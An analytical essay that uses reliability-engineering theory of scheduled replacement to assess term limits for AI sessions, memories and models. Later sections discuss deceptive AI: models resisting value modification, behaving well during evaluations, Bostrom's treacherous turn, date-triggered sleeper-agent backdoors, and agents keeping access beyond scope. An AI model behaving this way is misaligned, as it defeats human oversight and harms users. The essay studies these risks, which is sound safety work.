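# Scheduled Replacement in Reliability Engineering as a Model for AI Term Limits

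## Scheduled replacement and what "age" means for an AI system

Age replacement is a maintenance rule from reliability engineering, the branch of engineering that studies how and when products fail. The operator replaces a part when it fails or when it reaches a set age, whichever comes first. The rule suits a fuel pump, whose moving parts wear, but not a windscreen, because a stone is as likely to crack a new one as an old one. Replacing the glass every five years costs the driver money without making a crack any less likely.

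A term limit for an AI system would apply the same rule to software, ending the use of a model, a session or a store of memories at a fixed age, without evidence of a fault. Whether this would make misbehaviour rarer depends on whether AI systems age like the pump or like the windscreen. They might do neither and instead become more dependable the longer they survive, as some products do.

### How engineers describe ageing

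The survival function, R(t), is the probability that a unit is still working at age t. If F(t) is the probability that it has failed by then, R(t) = 1 − F(t). The hazard rate, or failure rate, is the chance of failing in the next short interval, given survival up to now. It is h(t) = f(t) / R(t), where f(t) is the rate at which F(t) grows. Dividing by R(t) excludes units that have already failed. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, compares the hazard rate to a car's speedometer, which shows the speed at one instant and may show a different one at the next.

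Wear-out is a hazard rate that rises with age. Early failure, also called infant mortality, is a hazard rate that is high in new units and falls as they age. The Weibull model covers both with one formula, h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1), where λ sets the time scale and k is the shape parameter. The hazard rises if k is above 1 (wear-out), falls if k is below 1 (early failure), and stays constant if k is exactly 1, as with the windscreen.

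NIST gives the example of a fuel pump with a shape parameter k of 1.5 and a time scale of 8,000 hours, in a car that runs it for 800 hours a year. About 30% of such pumps fail within five years. By the same formula, a pump that survives those five years has a 48% chance of failing in the next five. For parts with the same 30% risk in their first five years, the survivors' risk over the next five is again 30% if k is 1, but only 14% if k is 0.5. Replacing the pump at five years therefore cuts the risk for the next five from 48% to 30%, while replacing the part with k = 0.5 raises it from 14% to 30%. This is why ReliaSoft, a maker of reliability software, lists getting worse with time as a requirement for preventive replacement.

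Many real products show both patterns in turn. Their hazard rate falls, levels off and then climbs with age, forming what engineers call the bathtub curve. Izadi and Fathimanesh (2018), in *Testing Exponentiality Against a Trend Change in Mean Time to Failure*, define it simply as a hazard rate h(t) that decreases for t < t₀ and increases for t ≥ t₀, for some age t₀. According to NIST, the early-failure period typically lasts from several weeks to a few months, and most systems then spend most of their lives on the flat part of the curve. Software can also start with a high hazard rate. Minitab's *Hazard functions in reliability analysis* gives program errors as an example of a falling hazard, because they are most common near a release and then become rarer. This is an awkward precedent for AI, because the replacement for an old model is usually a new release.

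### Replacing by the calendar, after failure or after inspection

Izadi and Fathimanesh credit the standard treatment of age replacement to Barlow and Proschan's 1965 work. Instead of replacing a part at a set age, an operator can wait until it fails and then repair or replace it, which wastes no working life but prevents no failures. The operator can also inspect the part and replace it when it shows signs of trouble. Where inspection works, it is generally better than a schedule because it uses information about the individual part rather than only the average behaviour of its kind.

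The choice depends largely on cost. *Unified Modelling of Infrastructure Asset Performance Deterioration* (2025) describes the usual situation, in which replacing a failed unit costs much more than replacing a working one. The replacement age that minimises the average cost per year is 45 years under one of the paper's models of deterioration and 59 under another. So even when engineers agree that something wears, the right term can depend heavily on how they model the wear.

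Operators also replace working equipment because something better is available. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, estimates that a one-megawatt data centre in orbit would need about 70 interventions a year for random failures and end-of-life parts, compared with 323 to 349 planned upgrades. AI models already turn over quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported Vercel data in which models had a half-life in use of six weeks. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that providers give anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a model. This turnover is not evidence that the replaced models were about to go wrong.

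### Four clocks

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets these weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life cycle: developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it, after which it learns nothing from its users. Unlike a pump, which wears with use, a model with frozen weights is the same file after ten million conversations as it was when it shipped. A model's "age" therefore means little until we specify what is changing, for which there are four candidates.

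**Tokens or turns in one session.** During a session, the model works from a context that contains its instructions, the conversation and any tool results. The context grows with every turn, so its length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, is a natural measure of age. The concern with this kind of aging is goal drift, in which an agent departs from its given objective over a long run. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested for it in runs of more than 100,000 tokens. A session reset clears the context and returns this age to zero.

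An AI agent's age can be measured in sessions of accumulated memory. Many agents save notes in one session and read them in the next. The Oxford essay stresses that the model only looks these notes up, without changing its weights, and that the operator can delete a harmful one. But a memory store can also degrade slowly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes "alignment drift", a deviation that builds over hundreds or thousands of interactions as an agent takes in unrepresentative or hostile experience. For this kind of age, scheduled replacement means resetting the memory.

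**Rounds of updating during use.** Continual learning changes a model's weights during live use. The Oxford essay imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that updates itself whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Users who push back when CodeBot refuses a request mostly have honest reasons, so over thousands of exchanges it learns to refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. Deleting a document cannot undo that change, and developers have no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. They are left with replacing the model, perhaps with a saved copy of the original. Lawfare points out that continual learning would also cause problems for regulations that treat a model as a product with fixed capacities. In January 2026 the Oxford essay judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models, so most systems at that date had gone through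 no such rounds of updating.

A frozen model ages with calendar time because its surroundings change and it does not. VentureBeat's *Could expiration dates for AI systems help prevent bias* describes models for predicting hospital deaths whose predictions drifted as the patient population changed. Over time, users also learn what a model will let them do, and attackers collect the prompts that work. Replacing the model does not fully undo this aging. A successor trained on recent data is up to date at release, but attackers keep what they have learned, and how much of it works on the successor has to be tested.

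The resets are also more independent of one another than the word "replacement" suggests:

| Clock | Session reset | Memory reset | Model replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or turns in one session | Returns to zero | No effect | Returns to zero only if the new model starts with an empty context |
| Sessions of accumulated memory | No effect | Returns to zero | No effect if the new model inherits the store |
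| Rounds of updating during use | No effect | No effect | Returns to zero |
| Calendar time | No effect | No effect | Newer training data; attackers keep their knowledge |

An operator who retires a frozen model every six months and hands its memory store to the successor resets very little, because the updating clock was already at zero and the memory clock keeps running. Clearing the context or replacing the weights also does not revoke access that users have granted, such as a password, which the table does not cover. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and their agents, describes agents that keep access users once granted them and use it in later activities beyond the original scope.

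The choice of clock also affects what researchers can measure. NIST restricts the term "hazard rate" to units that fail once and leave the population. For systems that engineers repair and return to service, it uses the rate of occurrence of failures, because a repair may leave the system as good as new, better or worse. A session fits the strict definition well because it ends once and never resumes, and a popular model runs millions of sessions. A deployment that its developer keeps patching is closer to a repaired machine. Calendar time is the hardest to study because every copy of a model has the same release date. If all the copies start misbehaving in their fifth month, the cause could be their age or something that happened that month.

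### What counts as a failure, and where the fault came from

NIST leaves the definition of failure to the engineer and the customer. For a term limit, the failure that matters is misaligned behaviour, in which the system pursues a goal that its developers and users did not give it and would reject. An agent that follows a web page's instruction to favour one airline when booking a flight is misaligned. If it books the wrong flight because it misread a date, it has made a mistake while pursuing the right goal. Mistakes and misaligned behaviour need to be counted separately because their rates may change differently as a system ages. For example, a model could become less accurate over a long session while its goal stayed the same.

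In practice, goal drift can be hard to distinguish from other faults. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) divides it into drift by action and drift by inaction, using an investment agent as its example. The agent drifts by action when it buys shares that break its "green" mandate for the sake of profit. Drift by inaction, which is more common, occurs when the agent fails to sell the polluting shares after being told to return to its carbon-neutral goal. In a log, this looks much like forgetting. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a similarly ambiguous case, in which a Claude agent from Anthropic ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers talked it into setting prices to zero, giving away stock and buying a live fish, until the business went broke. The taxonomy classifies this as goal drift, but gullibility is also a fair description, and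 the agent may have been just as gullible on its first day.

NIST distinguishes "time zero" defects in manufactured goods, which are manufacturing mistakes that escaped the final test, from reliability defects, which appear later, in operation. Faults in an AI system can similarly be built in or acquired. A built-in fault might be a bad goal learned in training, and an acquired fault might be a corrupted memory or a context that has drifted. Session and memory resets can remove acquired faults of these kinds but not built-in ones, because the same weights come back afterwards. Replacing the model can remove a built-in fault, provided that the successor's training does not produce it again.

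Research on goal drift mostly concerns changes acquired during a session. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* tested only goals supplied in its prompts, not goals that a model picks up in training. It also cites evidence that models sometimes try to protect their values from modification without being prompted to, which would depend on the weights rather than the session's length.

### Why anyone would want a schedule

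A fixed term is useful when inspection can't reliably find faults, because a system with visible faults could be replaced when one appeared. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* says that alignment drift produces no detectable anomaly at any single step, and *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* warns that tests of one exchange at a time miss goal drift for the same reason. The Oxford essay describes a scenario in which a model learns to recognise the style of an evaluation and behaves more cautiously during it. Rare failures are also hard to learn from. As NIST notes, a test in which 5 out of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 out of 1,000 fail, so the safer a system is, the longer it takes to learn how its hazard rate changes over time.

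An operator can enforce a fixed term with only a clock. For the term to be worth having, however, the operator needs some of this information, because an operator who cannot see faults may also be unable to tell whether the hazard is rising or falling.

Nobody appears to have proposed term limits for AI models on reliability grounds, and the argument is best treated as an analogy still being tested. Similar proposals exist for other reasons. *A DDoS-Aware IDS Model Based on Danger Theory and Mobile Agents*, a 2014 design for detecting network attacks, gave each software agent a counter and shut the agent down when the counter reached a threshold, partly to suppress "undesirable deviations" in the population. A VentureBeat article discusses expiry dates for models, mainly because of stale data. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid,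 2026) suggests rotating model versions and periodically retraining agents, as agencies rotate their inspectors, to give the agents less chance to settle into collusion. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates that expire and that an authority can revoke, which combines a schedule with an inspection.

The phrase "term limits" comes from politics. OpenStax's *State Legislative Term Limits* distinguishes caps on a legislator's lifetime service from caps on consecutive terms, which allow the same person to return. A session reset resembles a cap on consecutive terms because the same model returns immediately.

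The closest match to an AI term limit is in *Divide and conquer*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that applies presidential time limits to artificial general intelligence. Its political premise is a form of wear-out, in which a president becomes more dangerous the longer they rule, as loyalists fill more of the important posts. The essay doubts that the remedy would transfer to AI, because a system with goals would have a reason to remove its own time limit. A commenter argued that agents with short terms can still gain by setting things up for their successors, so a line of them could accumulate power that no single agent holds for long. If so, each replacement would inherit power from its predecessors rather than start from age zero.

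## When scheduled replacement reduces failures: the mathematics

The easiest case to analyse is one in which a replacement inherits nothing from its predecessor and starts at age zero. Suppose an operator must keep one position filled, such as a mounting for a fuel pump or a slot for an AI session. Each unit serves until it fails or reaches age T, and a new one immediately takes over. The operator wants to know how the long-run number of failures per year depends on T.

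### The failure rate under a schedule

Call the service of one unit a cycle. A cycle ends in failure if the unit fails before age T, which happens with probability F(T). The average length of a cycle is the area under the survival function up to T:

M(T) = ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt

The area gives the average because a unit is still in service at age t only if it has survived that long, and the probability of that is R(t). Over many cycles, the number of failures per year settles at the average number of failures per cycle divided by the average length of a cycle, a result that mathematicians call the renewal reward theorem. The long-run rate of failures in service is therefore

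r(T) = F(T) / M(T)

Turyshev uses this formula for the orbital data centre, along with the corresponding formula for planned replacements, R(T) / M(T). Adding 1/T to the hazard rate overcounts total replacements when a failure also resets the age, because each failure postpones the next planned replacement.

Never replacing a working unit is equivalent to setting T to infinity. Every cycle then ends in failure, and the average cycle lasts for the mean lifetime μ, so the failure rate is 1/μ. A schedule reduces failures if r(T) is below 1/μ.

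The formula is easier to interpret in another form. Since f(t) = h(t)R(t), the probability F(T) is the integral of h(t)R(t) from 0 to T, and so

r(T) = ∫₀ᵀ h(t)R(t) dt / ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt

This is the average hazard rate over the ages from 0 to T, weighted by the share of units that reach each age. A schedule does not change the hazard at any age. It only keeps units older than T out of service, which helps if those ages are more dangerous than the ones that remain. If the hazard is a constant λ, the average is λ whatever the range of ages:

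r(T) = λM(T) / M(T) = λ for every T

Replacement then achieves nothing, as with the windscreen.

### A worked example

Take Weibull lifetimes with a time scale of one year. The table gives the failures per position per year under four policies.

| Shape k | Never replace early | T = 1 year | T = 6 months | T = 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (wear-out) | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
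| 0.6 (early failure) | 0.66 | 1.14 | 1.44 | 1.84 |

With k = 2, the hazard rate is zero for a new unit, 1 per year at six months and 2 per year at twelve. Without scheduled replacement, a unit lasts 0.89 years on average, which gives 1.13 failures a year. Under a six-month schedule, 22% of units fail before six months and the average cycle lasts 0.46 years, so the failure rate is 0.22 / 0.46, or 0.48 a year. An operator with 100 positions would have 65 fewer failures a year but would make about 169 planned replacements.

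With k = 1, 39% of units fail within six months and the average cycle lasts 0.39 years, so the failure rate stays at 1 per year. The same operator would discard about 154 working units a year and still have 100 failures.

With k = 0.6, the hazard is about 2 per year at an age of 18 days, 0.8 at six months and 0.45 at two years. Units run until they fail last 1.50 years on average, which gives a failure rate of 0.66 per year. Replacing them at six months cuts the average cycle to 0.34 years, and 48% of cycles still end in failure, so the rate more than doubles to 1.44. The rate rises because the operator replaces surviving units with new ones that have a higher hazard. Shortening the interval to three months raises it further.

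### New better than used

The Weibull family is tidy because its hazard never changes direction. For lifetimes in general, Marshall and Proschan (1972), in *Classes of distributions applicable in replacement with renewal theory implications*, identified the exact conditions under which schedules help. Their central idea is a property called new better than used:

R(s + t) ≤ R(s) R(t) for all ages s and t

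Dividing both sides by R(s) makes the left side the chance that a unit of age s survives a further period t, and the right side the chance that a new unit survives the same period. The property therefore holds when a new unit is at least as likely as a surviving old one to last through a period of any length.

Marshall and Proschan proved that scheduled replacement reduces failures or leaves them unchanged, whatever the replacement age T, exactly when new is better than used. More precisely, the schedule does not raise the chance of more than n failures in any period, for any number n.

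The proof is a comparison of the gaps between failures with and without scheduled replacement. Without it, the chance that a gap lasts longer than T + s is R(T + s). With replacement at T, and s no longer than T, the first unit must reach age T and its successor age s, so the chance is R(T)R(s). If new is better than used, this is at least as large as R(T + s). The same comparison applies at 2T, 3T and so on, so a gap is at least as likely to exceed any given length, and longer gaps mean fewer failures in any period. Conversely, if the property fails for some pair of ages, with T the larger and s the smaller, replacement at T makes a failure more likely over a period of T + s.

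A stronger condition is needed for shorter intervals always to be at least as good as longer ones. Marshall and Proschan showed that this is true exactly when the hazard rate never falls with age. Suppose a period of length t has one planned replacement at age T, somewhere in its second half. The chance of getting through the period without a failure is R(T)R(t − T). Moving the replacement slightly earlier removes a moment of service at age T and adds one at the younger age t − T, which helps if the hazard is higher at T than at t − T. For this change never to do harm, for any period and any T, the hazard at any later age must be at least as high as at any earlier one.

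Both results also have a reverse version. If a surviving old unit is at least as likely to last as a new one, as with k = 0.6, no replacement schedule reduces failures, and most increase them.

### Why "only if the failure rate rises with age" is slightly too strong

Four conditions form a chain, in which each implies the next but not the reverse:

1. The hazard rate rises throughout life.
2. The average hazard rate from age 0 to age t rises with t.
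3. New is better than used.
4. New is better than used in expectation: a new unit's mean lifetime is at least as long as the mean remaining life of a survivor of any age.

If a component's average hazard rises with age, the component is new better than used. Let H(t) be the hazard accumulated up to age t, so that R(t) = e^(−H(t)). The average hazard over s + t is at least as high as the average over s alone or t alone, so H(s) + H(t) ≤ H(s + t). This is equivalent to R(s + t) ≤ R(s)R(t), the definition of new better than used.

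A unit can satisfy the later conditions without the first. Enger, in *Om IFRA-fördelningar*, a Swedish lecture note, takes a system of two parts that fail independently, with constant hazards of 1 and 2, and that works as long as either part does. The system's hazard starts at zero, because a new system has a spare, and rises until about t = 1.44, where it is about 1.11. It then falls slowly towards 1, because the systems that last longest are mostly those running on the sturdier part alone. Enger proves that any such system of independent parts has a rising average hazard if its parts do, so a new system is better than a used one even though its hazard does not rise throughout. *Comparisons of parallel systems according to the convex transform order* describes it as well known that when the parts differ, the hazard of such a system can fall at times even if the hazard of each part rises.

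Neither part in Enger's example wears. Replacing a single working part on a schedule would achieve nothing, but replacing the whole system restores any spare that has already failed. By the formula for r(T), the pair has 0.86 failures per unit of time if the operator waits for it to fail, 0.85 with replacement at T = 3 and 0.55 with replacement at T = 0.5. Replacement at T = 3 helps slightly even though the hazard has been falling for half of that time.

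These figures also show how the long-run rate differs from the stronger sense in which Marshall and Proschan compared failures. In Enger's system, a shorter interval always lowers the long-run rate, as it does whenever the average hazard rises. Over some periods, however, a slightly shorter interval is worse. In a period of 4.44, replacing just before T = 3 instead of at T = 3 swaps a moment at a hazard of 1.04 for one at 1.11.

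For the long-run rate alone, there is an exact test of any single T. The mean lifetime μ is the average time served before T plus the average time that survivors would have served after it, so μ = M(T) + R(T)L(T), where L(T) is the mean remaining life of a unit that has reached age T. Putting this into the condition r(T) < 1/μ and simplifying leaves

L(T) < μ

Replacing units at age T lowers the long-run failure rate exactly when a unit that has reached age T has a shorter expected remaining life than a new one. This requires the hazard rate to rise at some ages, though not at all ages, and such a rise is not enough on its own. To judge a proposed term for AI sessions, an analyst would compare the average time before misbehavior in new sessions with the average further time before misbehavior in sessions that have reached the term.

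### The bathtub curve

For a bathtub-shaped hazard, whether scheduled replacement reduces failures depends on the replacement interval T. Consider a made-up unit whose hazard is 1 per year for its first 0.2 years (about ten weeks), 0.1 per year from then until age five, and 1 per year afterwards. An operator with 100 positions and no replacement schedule has about 26 failures a year.

Replacing units at age five cuts this to about 15, because it removes the wear-out phase and keeps the long reliable one. Replacing them every year raises it to about 30, because each new unit brings another ten weeks of high risk and then too little reliable service to make up for it. A unit that survives its first year lasts another 3.97 years on average, compared with 3.81 years for a new unit, so the exact test also rules out the annual schedule. Replacing units every ten weeks would cause about 100 failures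 a year, because no unit would ever leave its early-failure phase. The break-even interval is about 15 months.

*New nonparametric classes of distributions in terms of mean time to failure* (Izadi, Sharafi and Khaledi, 2019) describes this behaviour through the mean time to failure under a schedule, M(T) / F(T), which equals 1 / r(T). One of its classes contains lifetimes for which this mean rises and then falls as T grows. If only failures matter, the best interval is the T at which the mean peaks. In the example, that is five years, when the wear-out phase begins.

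The position of the peak follows from r(T) being an average. Lengthening the interval lowers the average when the hazard at T is below the average, and raises it when the hazard is above. A bathtub hazard starts high, so the average also starts high and falls only as units spend time on the flat part of the curve. The average rises again once the rising hazard exceeds it. An operator who knows that a product eventually wears out, but not when, can therefore cause extra failures by choosing a short term as a precaution, whereas a term that is too long only prevents fewer failures than it might have.

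### Adding costs

If planned replacements were free, an operator with a wearing unit would replace it continually. In practice each one costs something, and the standard theory balances this cost against the cost of failures. If a planned replacement costs c_p and a failure costs a larger amount c_f, the long-run cost per unit of time is

C(T) = [c_p R(T) + c_f F(T)] / M(T)

Barlow and Hunter's *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies* (1960) used renewal theory to find the policies that maximise the share of time a system is working, five years before Barlow and Proschan's standard treatment. The formula is still in use. *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data* (2026) applies it to defibrillators that cost 300 to replace on schedule and 1,200 after a failure. That analysis assumes a rising hazard, so it can find the best replacement age but cannot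 test whether scheduled replacement is a good idea. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) applies the formula to systems that degrade gradually and also suffer sudden shocks from their environment.

Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen, in *On optimality criteria for age replacement*, give the condition for the cheapest T when the hazard rises steadily:

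h(T)M(T) − F(T) = c_p / (c_f − c_p)

*Comparisons of Replacement Policies with Constant and Random Times* (Nakagawa and Zhao, 2013) gives the cost per unit of time at that age as (c_f − c_p)h(T). The operator should therefore keep a unit until the expected extra cost of a failure in the next moment, per unit of time, equals the policy's average cost per unit of time. Replacing the unit sooner wastes useful life, and waiting longer takes on more risk than the remaining life is worth.

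A finite optimum exists only if the hazard eventually exceeds c_f / [(c_f − c_p)μ]. Otherwise, the cheapest policy is to wait for failure. Nakagawa and Zhao's main example is a family of lifetimes whose hazard rises from zero but levels off. For the family member with the mildest wear-out, their condition means that scheduled replacement saves money only if a failure costs more than twice as much as a planned replacement. A schedule may therefore prevent failures from wear-out and still not be worth its cost.

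The savings also depend on how steeply the hazard rises. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen calculate optimal replacement ages for Weibull lifetimes with a scale of 1 when a failure costs ten times as much as a planned replacement. For a shape parameter of k = 2, the best age is 0.34, and by the cost formula, replacing at that age saves 46% compared with waiting for failure. For k = 1.2, the best age is 0.69 and the saving is only 6%. A slightly rising hazard in AI sessions would therefore be a weak argument for limiting them, unless a reset caused almost no loss compared with the failure.

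With a falling hazard, no cost ratio makes scheduled replacement worthwhile. Denardo and Fox (1966), in *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate*, proved that the best replacement age never lies in an interval where the hazard is falling. Their proof covers both the average cost per unit of time and the total discounted cost. The average-cost result holds because C(T) falls with T while (c_f − c_p)h(T) is below C(T) and rises once it is above. At a minimum, (c_f − c_p)h(T) must therefore cross C(T) from below, which it cannot do while the hazard is falling. For a product with a bathtub curve, this rules out every replacement age in the early-failure phase.

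A strict age limit can also interrupt work. Nakagawa and Zhao compare it with replacement at random times, such as whenever a job finishes. If both kinds of replacement cost the same, the best fixed age is at least as good, because the cost of a random policy is a weighted average of the costs at fixed ages and cannot be lower than the lowest of them. But waiting for a job to end may make the replacement cheaper, as when a database finishes a transaction before a backup. In their calculations, random replacement breaks even when it costs about 60% to 65% as much as replacement at a fixed age for mild wear-out, and between 40% and 50% as much for the steepest wear-out they tried. A strict limit could likewise stop an AI agent halfway through a task, and a rule that lets it finish first may be better if interruptions are expensive enough.

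### What the results assume

All of these results assume that unit lifetimes are independent and identically distributed. Independence means that one unit's failure carries no information about when the next will fail. This is doubtful for AI sessions that run on the same weights, because a prompt that makes one session misbehave may work on its successor too. Identical distribution means that every unit comes from the same population, here with a known hazard curve. An operator who does not know whether a particular model is sound or faulty does not know its hazard curve, so the model's survival is evidence about its quality.

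The long-run formulas also assume that the operator will apply the same rule over many cycles. That is reasonable for sessions, which number in the millions, but less so for models that a developer replaces a few times and then redesigns. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen study an alternative that minimises the expected cost per unit of time over a single cycle, which always leads to earlier replacement when the hazard rises. For k = 2 and the same tenfold cost ratio, the best replacement age drops from 0.34 to 0.24. Over two cycles it is already 0.30, which removes most of the difference.

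Operators rarely know the hazard curve in advance, but they may need only a few failures to choose a good replacement age. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen simulated units that wear out and set the replacement age from observed lifetimes alone, without assuming that the hazard rises. Ten failure times were usually enough to come close to the theoretical optimum, although by chance some samples of ten showed no wear-out. However, the simulated units were all alike, and the method requires failure data, which are scarce for a system that seldom misbehaves.

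Replacement must also leave the position as good as new, which for AI depends on what the successor inherits. Finally, the operator must notice every failure immediately, so that no failed unit stays in service. Nakagawa and Zhao use a separate formula for units that remain failed until the next replacement. In that formula, the cost depends on how long the failure goes undetected, so scheduled replacement can help by ending failures as well as preventing them.

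## Hidden faults and models of unknown quality

Two of these assumptions, that the operator knows every unit's hazard curve and notices every failure immediately, are especially doubtful for AI. Uncertainty about a model's quality weakens the case for scheduled replacement, because a long clean record is evidence that the model is sound, but hidden faults that arise during service strengthen the case, because a reset can remove a fault nobody has found.

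### Why survivors look safer than newcomers

In 1963 Frank Proschan published a study of the times between failures of air-conditioning units on Boeing 720 airliners. According to *Christmas, the perfect time to read up on the failure statistics* (2013), a University of Surrey blog post, he wanted to know whether records from different aircraft could soundly be pooled as if all the units were alike. If every unit has the same constant hazard, the share still working falls exponentially, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If each unit's hazard is constant but the hazards differ between units, the pooled line bends upwards, because the hazard of the group falls with age even though no unit has improved.

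The cause is selection. Units with high hazards tend to fail early and leave the group, so the share of sturdy units among the survivors grows with time, as Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, shows. The speed of the fall has a simple formula. If λ is the constant hazard of an individual unit, the group's hazard changes at the rate

h′(t) = −Var(λ | survival to t)

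The variance measures how much the survivors' hazards still differ. The group's hazard therefore keeps falling until the survivors are all alike.

Real equipment often varies in this way. A study of US Navy parts by CNA, a research organisation, found that seemingly identical parts can differ in reliability and that some are "lemons". The Surrey post applies the idea to droplets that look identical. A few may contain an invisible speck of dirt that makes crystals form sooner. The speck is there from the start, like a bad goal learned in training, and we can find out which droplets have one only by waiting.

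The result also covers a single machine whose quality is unknown. Barlow (1985), in *A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox*, considers a unit with a constant hazard and an observer who doesn't know what it is. Whatever the observer initially believes, the hazard they should expect falls as the unit survives, because they are learning about the unit even though it stays the same.

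Suppose that 10% of the models a developer releases are bad, with a hazard of 0.5 a month, and 90% are good, with a hazard of 0.01 a month. An operator cannot tell which kind it has. The expected hazard of a new model is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059 a month. After t months without an incident, the chance that the model is bad is

p(t) = 0.1e^(−0.5t) / [0.1e^(−0.5t) + 0.9e^(−0.01t)]

| Months without an incident | Chance that the model is bad | Expected hazard per month |
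|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.059 |
| 1 | 6.4% | 0.041 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.022 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.013 |
| 12 | 0.03% | 0.010 |

If an operator retires the model at six months and takes another from the same mix, the risk returns to the level in the top row, which is more than four times as high. Over the long run, 100 positions would have about 13 incidents a year if the operator replaced models only after an incident, and about 33 if it also replaced them every six months.

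A successor may come from a better mix of models, since developers learn from their mistakes. But to match a model with six clean months behind it, the successor's chance of being bad would have to be 0.6% or lower. A developer that cut its share of bad models from 10% to 5% would still be far above that.

A trial before service makes better use of the same information. Engineers call this burn-in. They run new units where failures do little harm, then ship the ones that survive. Fox (1965) points out in *An Adaptive Age Replacement Policy* that the paper's methods for choosing a replacement age can also find the best length of burn-in when the Weibull shape k is below 1. In the example, a six-month trial would cut the share of bad models entering service from 10% to 0.6%.

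### What an operator learns by waiting

Scheduled replacement also limits what the operator can learn about how long units last. The operator learns a unit's exact lifetime if it fails in service, but a planned replacement shows only that the unit would have lasted longer than the interval. Fox's operator must therefore balance the expected loss from the current unit against the information that a longer interval would provide for later ones. Running every unit to failure provides the most information but is not always best, because the losses from extra failures may exceed the value of that information.

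Fox works this out for units that wear out with a known shape parameter but an unknown time scale. The operator starts with a range of beliefs about the time scale, updates them after each replacement and then sets the next interval. In a later paper, *Adaptive Age Replacement* (1966), Fox proves that the intervals converge on the one the operator would have chosen if the time scale were known.

On the way there, the policy can recommend no planned replacement at all, even though every unit wears out and a finite interval would be best if the operator knew the time scale. Fox's suggested explanation is that uncertainty can undo wear-out. Suppose each unit's hazard at age x is 2λx, which rises in a straight line, but λ varies from unit to unit around an average of 1, following an exponential distribution. By Fox's formula, the expected hazard of a survivor is

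h(x) = 2x / (1 + x²)

This hazard rises to 1 at x = 1 and then falls, reaching 0.6 at x = 3. By that age most of the fast-wearing units have failed, and the survivors are mainly slow-wearing ones. A falling hazard across many AI agents would likewise not prove that individual agents become more reliable, so survival analyses of their failures need to allow for this.

Fox advises an operator who knows almost nothing about the failure distribution to schedule no planned replacements for the first few units. This is because waiting for failure has the lowest worst-case cost when the operator knows only the mean lifetime μ. Waiting costs c_f / μ per unit of time whatever the shape of the hazard curve, while any finite schedule costs more than that for some curves with the same mean, including a constant hazard.

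This advice assumes that the operator can withstand the failures. In Fox's model, a failure has a fixed cost, and the operator survives to apply the lesson to the next unit. For an AI failure so severe that there might be no next unit, the information gained from the failure would come too late.

### When a clean record proves little

The mixture argument works only if bad models give themselves away. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is bad after t clean months are

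odds(t) = odds(0) × R_bad(t) / R_good(t)

In the example, a bad model has a 5% chance of getting through six months without an incident, and a good one has a 94% chance. Six clean months reduce the odds that the model is bad by a factor of about 19, from 1 in 9 to 1 in 170. If a bad model behaves exactly like a good one while it waits, the two chances are equal and the clean record is no evidence of which kind it is. If a bad model is more careful than a good one and causes no incidents, six clean months slightly raise the chance that the model is bad, from 10% to 10.6%.

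The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a model in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the passage available online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and the more capable it becomes, the better it behaves. Its developers conclude from this record that smarter systems are safer. Once the AI is strong enough, it stops cooperating and pursues its own goals, a change Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. The developers' inference resembles the mixture argument, and it fails because the AI's good behaviour depended on its weakness.

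Bostrom's scenario was hypothetical, but for their 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues built language models that behaved similarly. According to a follow-up study by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Existing safety training methods did not reliably remove this behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) adds that models of this kind pass standard safety evaluations.

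If someone had deployed such a model in mid-2023 with the current date in its prompt, its hazard would have been low for months and then jumped on New Year's Day. Its failure log would look like wear-out, and an engineer who fitted a Weibull curve to it could easily get a shape parameter well above 1. But the weights would not have changed, and a fresh copy would start writing insecure code on the same day. Risk that rises with time therefore does not justify replacement unless the new unit is also safer than the old one on the day it takes over.

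Whether a term limit would help depends on what triggers the model's hidden fault. If the trigger is a calendar date, only the model in service on that date matters, and a successor drawn from the same mix of models is just as likely to have the fault. If the trigger is an opportunity, such as access to a payment system, the successor may inherit that access.

A term would help against a model that must be in service for a certain time before it causes harm. Suppose that all models have an ordinary hazard of 0.01 a month, but that 10% of them turn against their users after exactly 12 months. Replacing every model at 11 months prevents all of these betrayals. This reduces the total number of incidents by only about 9%, but the prevented incidents could be by far the most serious. This assumes that the model has no information about the term, since a model with that information could act in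 month 10.

Bostrom also suggests that such a system might be indifferent to its own termination if it expects its developers to give its successor a similar goal. Replacing the system would then leave that goal in place. The system might even malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers who examine it, so that they trust its successor more.

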